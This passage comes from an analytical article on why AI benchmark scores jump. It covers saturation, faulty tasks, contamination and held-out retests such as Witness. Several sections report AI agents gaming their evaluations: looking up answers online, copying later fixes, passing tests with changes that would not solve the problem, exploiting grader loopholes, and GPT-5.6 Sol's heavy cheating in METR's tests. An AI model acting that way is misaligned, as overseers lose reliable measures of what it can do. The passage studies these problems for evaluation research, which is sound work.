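The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as the difference between them becomes larger than the noise. The researchers call an index of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. They calculate the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of tasks, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

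They applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which they took from AI companies' reports and widely cited papers. Saturation was high in 15 of these and very high in another 14. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was weak enough to be due to chance.

The count of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the square root. If the top five models on a 100-task benchmark score between 90% and 95%, the index is 0.83. With the ordinary standard error, it would be 0.16, which counts as low. When the researchers made this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of the benchmarks remained similar. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks compare in saturation than of how many are saturated.

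The index also doesn't account for the second condition, because its ceiling is the best score so far. For ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, when no model scored above 0.5%, the index comes to at least 0.96. After Opus 5's result in July, it was below 0.1. By 22 November, the top five scores on ARC Prize's list lay between 97.46% and 100%, and the index had risen to 0.82. Only the November figure reflects saturation, since the spring figure was high because the models all scored close to zero. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that high values can occur at low scores, so some of their 29 benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated.

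Of the design features examined, a benchmark's age and number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Open-ended questions prevented saturation no better than multiple choice, and avoiding templates made no clear difference. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to take longer to saturate than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

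The researchers also conclude that keeping test data private doesn't prevent saturation. The evidence is thin, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Having experts write the tasks was the only design choice that seemed to help. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of one that had resisted saturation. Expert design may delay saturation, but it evidently doesn't prevent it, since ten entries on ARC Prize's list now tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 is 95.8%.

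A saturated benchmark can still be useful. If its tasks are sound and cover the ability well, scores of 99% for every top model show that those models can do what it tests. But the scores can't show which model is best or how much further the models have improved.

### Half the gap in five tasks

A system that improves from 90% to 95% on a benchmark of 100 tasks closes half the gap by solving five more tasks. If the two scores come from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, so two equally good systems would differ by five points or more about one time in six. The earlier example, a rise from 10% to 55%, also closes half the gap, but chance could not plausibly produce it.

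A jump in score can come from very few tasks. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 43 problems in its current version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Fable 5's score as 88%, which corresponds to 38 problems. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 42. Astra solved four more problems than Fable 5, which closed 80% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

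Faulty tasks make scores near the top of the scale even harder to interpret. If five of the 100 tasks reject every correct answer, the highest possible score is 95%, and the system that went from 90% to 95% has reached the maximum. A much better system released later would also score 95%, and readers might wrongly conclude that AI had reached a limit.

Something like this may have happened on MMLU, where Krakauer's fitted curve levels off at 94%. Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a perfect test-taker would score about 93.5%. The match could be a coincidence. The curve is based on seven data points, and a model can still get credit on a faulty question by giving the answer the key wrongly lists as correct.

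### When a score exceeds the share of sound tasks

Errors can be far more common than that. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, which fixed errors in 42% of its problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Corrections on this scale can create a jump by themselves. Suppose a model can solve 80% of sound problems, but 42% of the problems have errors that cause every correct answer to be marked wrong. The model scores 46%. After the corrections it scores 80%, and it appears to have closed 63% of the gap without improving. This is the worst case, because some errors affect only a problem's wording and not its answer. Still, scores on the old and new versions of FrontierMath can't be safely compared unless somebody reruns the old model on the corrected problems.

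The later scores suggest that the corrections to Tier 4 worked. Astra could hardly have reached 97.6% if many of the remaining problems had wrong answers. Without the corrections, its score might have levelled off much lower, even as the model improved.

SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software repairs, has the reverse problem. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If those tasks were impossible to pass, no system could score above about 70%, but Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports 80.3% for Fable 5.

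The score is a mixture of results on the two kinds of task:

score = sound share × success on sound tasks + broken share × pass rate on broken tasks

Even if Fable 5 solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 34% of the broken ones, since 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 34% is about 80.3%. If it passed every broken task, it solved only 72% of the sound ones. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% according to Leodex, so by the same calculation it solved between 41% and 84% of the sound tasks. The two ranges overlap, so the totals alone don't prove that Fable 5 is better at sound software tasks. But GPT-5.5 could only be as good if it failed most of the broken tasks and Fable 5 passed most of them.

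A model can pass a broken task in several ways. The tests may be too lenient and accept a repair that doesn't work, in which case the score would overstate the model's ability. The instructions may leave out a detail that the tests require, such as the name of a function, and the model may guess it, partly by luck and partly from familiarity with how programmers usually work. The model may also have been trained on the original repair, as OpenAI found for some problems in the related SWE-bench Verified, and would then be reproducing it rather than solving the task.

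The 30% estimate could also be too high. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, and its GPT-5.5 was almost 22 points behind Fable 5, so OpenAI had some incentive to find faults. Its earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified shows why the choice of tasks to inspect matters. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. But auditing problems that models often fail is a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass.

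Publishing each model's results separately for sound and broken tasks would be the best way to settle the question. If Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 held up on the sound tasks, the faults would matter little to the comparison. If the lead came mostly from broken tasks that give no hint of what their tests require, Fable 5 would most likely have seen the answers.

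## How a score can rise without the ability

The easiest way to do well on a test without the ability is to have seen the answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model may have met a benchmark's tasks or answers in its training data, which includes much of the public internet, or it may look them up during the test if it can go online. Either way, the effect on the score is:

inflation = share of tasks seen × (pass rate on those tasks − pass rate without having seen them)

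Suppose a model could solve half of a benchmark's tasks without having seen them, but it has seen a fifth of them and passes 95% of those. This inflates its score by 0.2 × (95 − 50), or 9 points, to 59%. If the previous model had seen none of the tasks and scored 40%, AI appears to have closed 32% of the gap to 100%. The true gain, from 40% to 50%, closes only 17%.

However, contamination doesn't always produce a jump. If the previous model had seen the same tasks and also passed 95% of them, it would have scored 51%. The score would then rise by 8 points, slightly less than the true gain of 10, and close 16% of the gap. Exposure to the same tasks inflates both scores, so contamination produces a false jump only when the new model has seen more of the benchmark than the old one.

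### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real open-source project. The agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before anyone fixed it. It has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The original human fixes are on the internet, so they can easily end up in training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two investigations. The first is the audit mentioned above, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining seven had other faults.

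Such faults lower scores, but they also make contamination easier to notice, because a model that passes anyway may have seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its private reasoning on one of them included the approximate software version that introduced the setting the hidden tests required.

The second investigation tested the models' memory directly. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to get details of the benchmark from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5 had the correct fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for this, and people reviewed the clearest cases.

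There is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. The 31 nearly impossible problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the record had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore account for an increase of that size. But earlier models had probably seen many of the same fixes, and GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details.

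OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful progress, and it stopped reporting them. This was sensible, given so many faulty tasks and a record score above 80%. OpenAI also claimed that gains increasingly reflect exposure to the problems, but its evidence doesn't establish this, because it didn't measure whether newer models had been exposed to more of them than older ones.

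A contaminated model typically does better on tasks that were public before it was trained than on newer tasks of the same difficulty. It may also pass tasks whose descriptions don't contain enough information to solve them. The same memory test found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, where no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it also has faulty tasks.

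### Answers found during the test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched the logs of its past agent tests for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a model exploiting a difference between what a task is meant to measure and how it works. This includes finding the answer instead of working it out, as well as fooling the grader.

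CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it used language models to review them. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the models received each log with the intended solution and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated. People then checked every case where cheating appeared to have succeeded.

One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges come from past competitions, and participants have posted many of the solutions online. CAISI found three attempts in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the solution, and one in which o3 did. These four attempts were 0.3% of the Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked at a later version of the code that already contained the fix. Those two cases were 0.1% of the logs for all five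 models tested, but they added 0.4 points to o3's score.

CAISI may have missed some cases, but the true rates would have to be many times higher to explain a jump of 20 points. More capable agents might search more effectively, and on Cybench only the two relatively recent models succeeded this way. A tester can measure the effect of searching by running the same model with and without internet access. This comparison isn't perfect, because agents also go online for legitimate reasons, such as installing software or reading documentation.

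CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the centre now runs its coding tests offline. For hacking tests, it allows software installation and access to approved sites. Even an offline agent may find the answer in the test environment itself. Agents taking CAISI's version of Cybench found one solution in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

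Looking up answers can't explain the record scores on ARC-AGI-3, because models in the Standard harness have no tools and can't go online.

### Training for the format

A developer can raise a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 without seeing the private games or their answers. The 25 public games show what the screen looks like, which moves are possible and what kinds of rules to expect, and the foundation has published its scoring formula. A developer could make thousands of similar games, have a model play them, and reward it for winning in few moves. The Decoder notes that people could also label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles for the model to learn from.

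Training that targets a benchmark's format rather than its actual tasks isn't necessarily cheating. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation itself provides 400 public training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says they are meant to show the format and teach test-takers the basic concepts the puzzles assume. Chollet's rule against harnesses that contain knowledge of a benchmark's format covers only the software around the model. A model can acquire the same knowledge in training, where testers can't see it.

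A model that plays thousands of small games learns some things that are useful only on the test, such as which mechanics the designers tend to use and how the score penalises wasted moves. It may also learn skills that are useful almost anywhere, such as trying out an idea before relying on it or noticing that a plan has failed.

Programming may be a precedent. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games, told The Decoder that coding models first saturated simple tests such as HumanEval and then moved on to contests with constantly changing problems. Today's coding agents resulted from that process. If he is right, training for one benchmark after another can eventually produce a broad ability, even if the first large gain is mostly narrow.

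The effect of targeted training is hard to measure. Measuring it directly would require training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practised the format, then comparing their scores. Only the developer can do this, and it has little reason to publish the result. Suppose one model rises from 8% to 30% because it reasons better in general, and another makes the same gain through practice on similar games. Both may score 30% on private games as well as public ones, so keeping the tasks secret doesn't show which model reasons better.

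The two explanations can also both be true. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's gain in July to stronger logical reasoning, while The Decoder raised the possibility of targeted training and cited a private retest with a smaller gain. Anthropic could have strengthened the model's reasoning by training it on such games. We can't tell from the score alone how Anthropic did so, or whether the improvement extends to other kinds of problems. Targeted training should produce a large gain on every task set in the familiar format, and a smaller one on tests of the same ability that look different.

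### Shortcuts past the grader

Most agent benchmarks use a program to decide whether the agent has succeeded. The program checks only what its designers thought of, so an agent can sometimes pass without doing the task. In CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have solved the problem in real use. Those five passes added one percentage point to its score.

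Loopholes mattered more on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to attack a server through a specified security flaw. In 4.8% of the logs, the agent achieved the required result without using that flaw. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that poor task design contributed at least as much as any one model's tendency to cheat.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, so the low success rates don't mean that agents rarely look for shortcuts. Every model CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded. NIST warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding shortcuts. In CAISI's SWE-bench Verified results, though, the newer GPT-5 never cheated successfully, while the smaller o4-mini did so most often.

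*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for finding such weaknesses and applies it to ten widely used agent benchmarks. In seven, the task setup meant that an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. Grading was also unreliable in seven of the ten.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Error found |
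|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Write programs for graphics chips | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Complete tasks on websites | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Handle customers' requests | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming jobs | 100% possible without doing any |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Use the Chrome browser | 28 points too low |

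Correcting CVE-Bench reduced its overstatement of agents' performance by 33 points. Most of those 33 points came from a single check that accepted signs of an attack as proof that the attack had worked.

These figures measure different things. The 31 points for KernelBench come from re-examining programs that an AI system had written, many of which would fail on inputs the tests left out. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by exploiting the weakness, but Zhu and colleagues don't show that any agent on the leaderboard did so.

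A scoring error inflates a new model's gain only if it raises that model's score more than the old model's. If a lenient check adds about 30 points to every model's score, the difference between the old and new scores may still be about right. But if only the new model finds the loophole, all 30 points look like progress, which would be more than the 22 points Opus 5 gained in July.

A score may have risen without the ability if an agent passes hard tasks while failing easy ones, or if several models pass the same few tasks in an unintended way. The clearest sign is a score that drops when someone closes a loophole in the benchmark and reruns the same model. On one type of attack in CVE-Bench, success rates fell by 10 points after such a correction.

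Some users think recent models are particularly good at pleasing a grader. In a review, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, and it isn't a reason to doubt the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores (100% with the Provider Adapter, 70.3% in the Standard harness), because no AI judges the moves in that benchmark.

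### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows a much larger effect. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model itself can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

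In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depends mostly on how one counts the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
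|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight honestly, passes six by cheating and fails six. Its success rate is 40% (8/20) if cheating counts as failure, 70% (14/20) if it counts as success, and 57% (8/14) if the cheating attempts are left out. The rule for counting cheating therefore determines whether the model is above or below the 50% mark on these tasks. If it is above, METR has to estimate how much longer a task could be before the rate falls to 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the longest tasks take people about a day, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours is far longer than any of them.

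METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure is strict, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes the model always could have. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. According to Transformer, a time horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6. Without a check for cheating, the reported time horizon would have been about 24 times as long, and readers would have seen an enormous jump.

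METR also thinks a model's cheating rate depends partly on the harness's prompts and the wording of the instructions. CAISI found that some of its own instructions were unclear and added rules, such as a ban on looking up Cybench solutions. Differences in wording can therefore affect a comparison between two models even when the tasks and grader are the same.

### Why researchers want to read the logs

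A log records what an agent was told, what it did and how the grader judged the result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can trust an agent's score without examining these records. The score alone doesn't distinguish an agent that fixed a bug from one that copied the fix.

Even with better benchmarks, it would probably still be necessary to read agents' logs, because many popular benchmarks have had faults and even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut. Finding a shortcut does take some skill, but a win achieved that way shouldn't count the same as any other. A benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will do elsewhere, where the same shortcut may not exist.

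The third objection is that people can't read so many long logs, and the AI models that read them instead make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, but their own results show that people still need to check the models' output. They found 25 faulty tasks by hand among the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. GPT-5 flagged 35, but only 23 of those were among the 25. Human reviewers don't fully agree either. A team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 found by hand.

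Logs are most useful for detecting shortcuts and answers looked up during the test. They may also show signs of earlier exposure, as GPT-5.2's reasoning did. They are much less useful for detecting targeted training, because the log of a model that has practised similar games may show only good play.

Outsiders often can't check whether a higher score reflects greater ability, because many companies publish only the scores. The SWE-bench leaderboard also publishes logs. After users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, they could use the logs to see how much this had affected the results. ARC Prize publishes replays of models playing the public games.

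### Faults that hold scores down

Faults can also hide ability, so checking only for inflated scores isn't enough. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring error that made METR's tests understate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, overly strict margins for numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. In a hacking test, installing some missing software raised performance by 10%.

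Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Those 13 tasks are 28% of the total, so the estimate is right only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13, and the true effect was probably smaller.

τ-bench has faults in both directions. Some airline tasks are deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and an agent that does nothing passes them. But many possible tasks have contradictory rules, unclear instructions or errors in the database. Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models and counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in all five attempts. The average score was 20.8%. If the impossible tasks were still the same, doing nothing would have scored 38%.

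When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average rose to 40.0%, so the models must have averaged only 1.6% on the faulty half. As with the FrontierMath corrections, removing faulty tasks can look like progress, and here it would appear to close 24% of the gap to 100%. The 40.0% may not be exact, because the AI reviewers were told to consider only failed attempts. Reviewing failures is a good way to find tasks that are unfairly hard, but not ones that are too easy to pass.

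Faults like these can also make real progress look small. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution, and a new model solves 60% of the working tasks where the old one solved 40%. The reported score rises only from 20% to 30%, which closes 13% of the gap to 100%. On the working tasks alone, the new model closes 33% of the gap.

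## Held-out tests and what each kind rules out

The best way to find out why a score jumped is usually to give the same models a held-out test, one whose tasks the developer could not have trained on or tuned against. The less the held-out test resembles the original benchmark, the more explanations it rules out if the gain repeats.

| Follow-up test | What a repeated gain rules out | What could still explain the gain |
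|---|---|---|
| An outsider reruns the same benchmark | Misreporting, luck in the model's answers | Luck in the choice of tasks, memorised tasks |
| Private tasks from the same benchmark | Memorised public tasks | Leaks, practice on the format |
| New tasks written after training | Leaks | Practice on the format |
| A different test of the same ability | Practice on the format | A skill too narrow to be useful |
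| Real work | A narrow skill | Strength in only the kind of work tested |

Both the old and the new model have to take the follow-up test, in the same setup. Suppose the record on a benchmark rises from 40% to 60%, but the new model scores only 50% on a set of private tasks. If the old model scores 30% on them, the private tasks are simply harder, and the whole 20-point gain has carried over. If the old model scores 45%, only a quarter of the gain has:

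share carried over = gain on the follow-up test / gain on the original benchmark

A gain that carries over to a held-out test is easier to interpret than one that doesn't. A gain may fail to carry over because the held-out test is too hard or too easy to show an improvement, or because its harness suits the old model better. Gains that attract attention because they are large also normally shrink somewhat when retested.

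### OpenAI's o3 on old and new puzzles

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the older of its two static puzzle benchmarks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

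The preview scored slightly higher on the public puzzles, at 82.8% and 91.5%. With only 100 semi-private puzzles, chance could explain both differences. Memorising public puzzles can hardly explain a rise of 70 points. But OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training, so practice on the format could still explain part of the jump.

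ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but more complex puzzles. Before its launch, the foundation expected that o3 might score under 30% on it, even with a lot of computing power. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's public release of o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort in April 2025, and that the leaderboard later gave 3.0%. Most attempts with more computing power failed or ran out of time. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the version tested in December, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the change of model and how much from the new puzzles.

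People seem to have found the new puzzles only a little harder, averaging 60% compared with 64% on the old public ones, though under different conditions. But the foundation looks for puzzles that people can solve and current AI can't, so first scores on any successor benchmark will be low partly by design. The 3% score is good evidence that the released o3 had a narrow skill, but weak evidence that the December jump was an artefact.

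Later models soon caught up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, less than 15 months after o3's 2.9%, and ARC Prize measured 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 the same month. Anyone who dismissed o3's jump in the spring of 2025 would have badly underestimated how much such models would improve.

Training on similar puzzles may also have contributed to this later progress. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a kind of overfitting that private puzzles can't prevent. If the private puzzles are very similar to the public ones, a model trained on many public examples can do well on puzzles it has never seen. The foundation believes this has happened on both of its older benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the colours ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation couldn't tell whether Google had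 trained for the benchmark on purpose or how much this familiarity raised the score.

Scores fell sharply when the foundation changed the test's format. Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, but when ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with games in March, no model scored above 0.5%.

### Why repeated use wears out a test

Even a private test doesn't stay held out forever, because the developer learns something about the tasks from every score. A developer who keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the ones that lower it will gradually fit the system to those tasks without ever seeing them.

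Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) that repeatedly submitting answers to the same test and seeing the scores can produce a good score with no ability at all. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers. About 46 of them will score above 50% by luck. A majority vote among those 46 on each question will score about 72% on average. On 100 new questions, without seeing any scores, the same method would score 50% on average.

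The damage depends on whether the developer reacts to the scores. With n questions and k submissions, the possible error in the best score grows roughly as follows:

submissions fixed in advance: √(log k / n)

submissions that depend on earlier scores: up to √(k / n)

Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first error by 1.7 and the second by 10. Picking the best of several finished variants falls under the first case, so its bias grows slowly.

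Testers can limit the damage by revealing less. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a filter that compares a system's results on the training data and the held-out data. If the results are about the same, the developer learns only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer sees the held-out score with random noise added. Both methods keep a test useful for many more submissions.

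Reusing a test seems to have distorted the scores of older AI systems surprisingly little. Researchers had reused the test images of ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs, for years. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set by the same procedure. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and models that had gained more on the old images also gained more on the new ones. It is therefore unlikely that researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test. Accuracy probably dropped because the new images were somewhat harder.

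Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that these findings deeply surprised them. They also cite a study of contests on Kaggle, the competition platform where most of them work. The study found that public leaderboard rankings predicted rankings on private data very well, even with thousands of teams.

The evidence from early chatbots is more mixed. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of grade-school maths problems in the style of the popular benchmark GSM8K. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had learned some of the old ones. The strongest models did about equally well on both.

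It's less clear whether this reassuring pattern holds for agents. The ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training images, whereas a modern model may have trained on public discussions of the test. Its developer can also tune the harness, not only the model.

### Tasks that did not exist during training

To rule out leaks, a tester needs tasks that are new to the model. Sculley and colleagues propose a strict rule that a test counts as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model's servers. By that rule, the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 leaked in March 2026, when the foundation first ran commercial models on them.

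Kaggle has met this standard in several ways. In CAFA 5, a contest on protein function, teams predicted what certain proteins do before any laboratory had established the answers. The organisers waited months for the results and then scored the predictions. The Konwinski Prize tests agents on software repairs. Its organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on problems that users reported in the meantime. For a mathematics contest, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems.

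These methods work well, but they have three limits. A frozen model has to run on the organisers' computers without internet access, and the companies with the strongest models rarely hand them over. Three months is also a long wait in a field where 41 days separated the ARC-AGI-3 records of Opus 5 and Astra. Finally, newly reported software problems look much like earlier ones, so a model that has practised the format keeps its advantage.

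### Claude Opus 5 on Witness

ARC Prize measured Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and less than two months later Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The Decoder considered targeted training plausible because Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public.

Guanghan Ning's private benchmark, Witness, is named after a 2016 video game. The player draws a path through a grid from a start to a goal and must work out hidden rules about which paths are valid. Opus 5 scored 43.4 in July, in a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

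In one game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern fitted a model trained on data from the genre, though he added that Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results didn't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. A game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while scoring far lower overall. Because Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, he wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks before judging how broad the gain was. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, but they were far smaller than its gains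 on ARC-AGI-3.

Kamradt was right that two games can't establish a pattern, especially two that people noticed because they were striking. In September, *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported fuller results from 18 models on 17 private games, with five runs of each game. It used ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula and based its main score on the first five levels. These scores are lower than July's, and the two sets shouldn't be mixed. The table shows how the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 depended on the harness.

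| Harness | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness harness, board described in text | 22.8 | 30.6 | 7.8 |
| Witness harness, board as a raw grid | 11.0 | 30.3 | 19.3 |
| Minimal harness, similar to ARC-AGI-3's | 3.3 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Prime-Agent, which lets the model run code | 59.9 | 68.1 | 8.2 |

On ARC-AGI-3, the gain between the same two models was 28.7 points, so between 27% and 67% of it carried over to Witness. The comparison is rough because a point on one benchmark isn't worth the same as a point on another. The Prime-Agent scores are also less certain, because Anthropic's content filter often blocked the models from continuing and the researchers stopped after two runs.

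When the researchers replaced the text description in the Witness harness with a raw grid of 64 by 64 cells, the size ARC-AGI-3 uses, Opus 4.8 lost half its score and Opus 5 lost almost nothing. This suggests that some of the improvement came from Opus 5 being much better at reading such grids. Practice on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would have this effect, but so would a general improvement in handling spatial information.

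Witness's format also overlaps with ARC-AGI-3's, because Ning and colleagues built Witness with the same software tools. A model that has practised for ARC-AGI-3 might therefore have an advantage on both. Seventeen games is also a small sample. If the correlation between the two models' results were 0.5, the standard error of the 7.8-point gain could be as large as 11 points. The difference between the gains on the two benchmarks would then be less than two standard errors.

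The ranking of the models carried over better than the size of the gains. Across all 20 levels of each Witness game, GPT-6 Astra scored 11.3, Opus 5 scored 9.4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 1.8. The order was the same on ARC-AGI-3, much as the ImageNet models kept their order on new photographs. On the first five levels alone, however, Opus 5 led Astra 30.6 to 27.6, and four models are too few to show that rankings carry over for agents in general.

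September's jump therefore carried over even less than July's. Astra scored 32.5 points higher than Opus 5 in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, but only 1.9 points higher across all levels of Witness. Astra finished ten of its 85 Witness runs, compared with two for Opus 5, though those ten could come from two games that it won every time. Witness may understate the difference, because a run ends at the first level the model fails and every later level counts as zero.

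A larger test could decide between Ning's explanation and a broad gain in reasoning. Both Opus models would play many games with familiar mechanics and many with unfamiliar ones, in the same harness and preferably in a format unlike ARC-AGI-3's. Most of the gain should come from the familiar games if training on the genre explains the jump, whereas Opus 5 should gain about as much on the unfamiliar ones if it reasons better in general. If the gain varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 40 points, the test would need about 57 games of each kind for a 15-point difference in average gain to reach two standard errors.

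Until someone runs such a test, the most plausible reading is that Opus 5 improved at rule discovery in general, but by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

### What practice on puzzle games can teach

Practice on a format might also teach a broader ability. To test this, Ning and colleagues trained an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 Witness games, rewarding it for each level it solved. They then compared it with a copy without this training.

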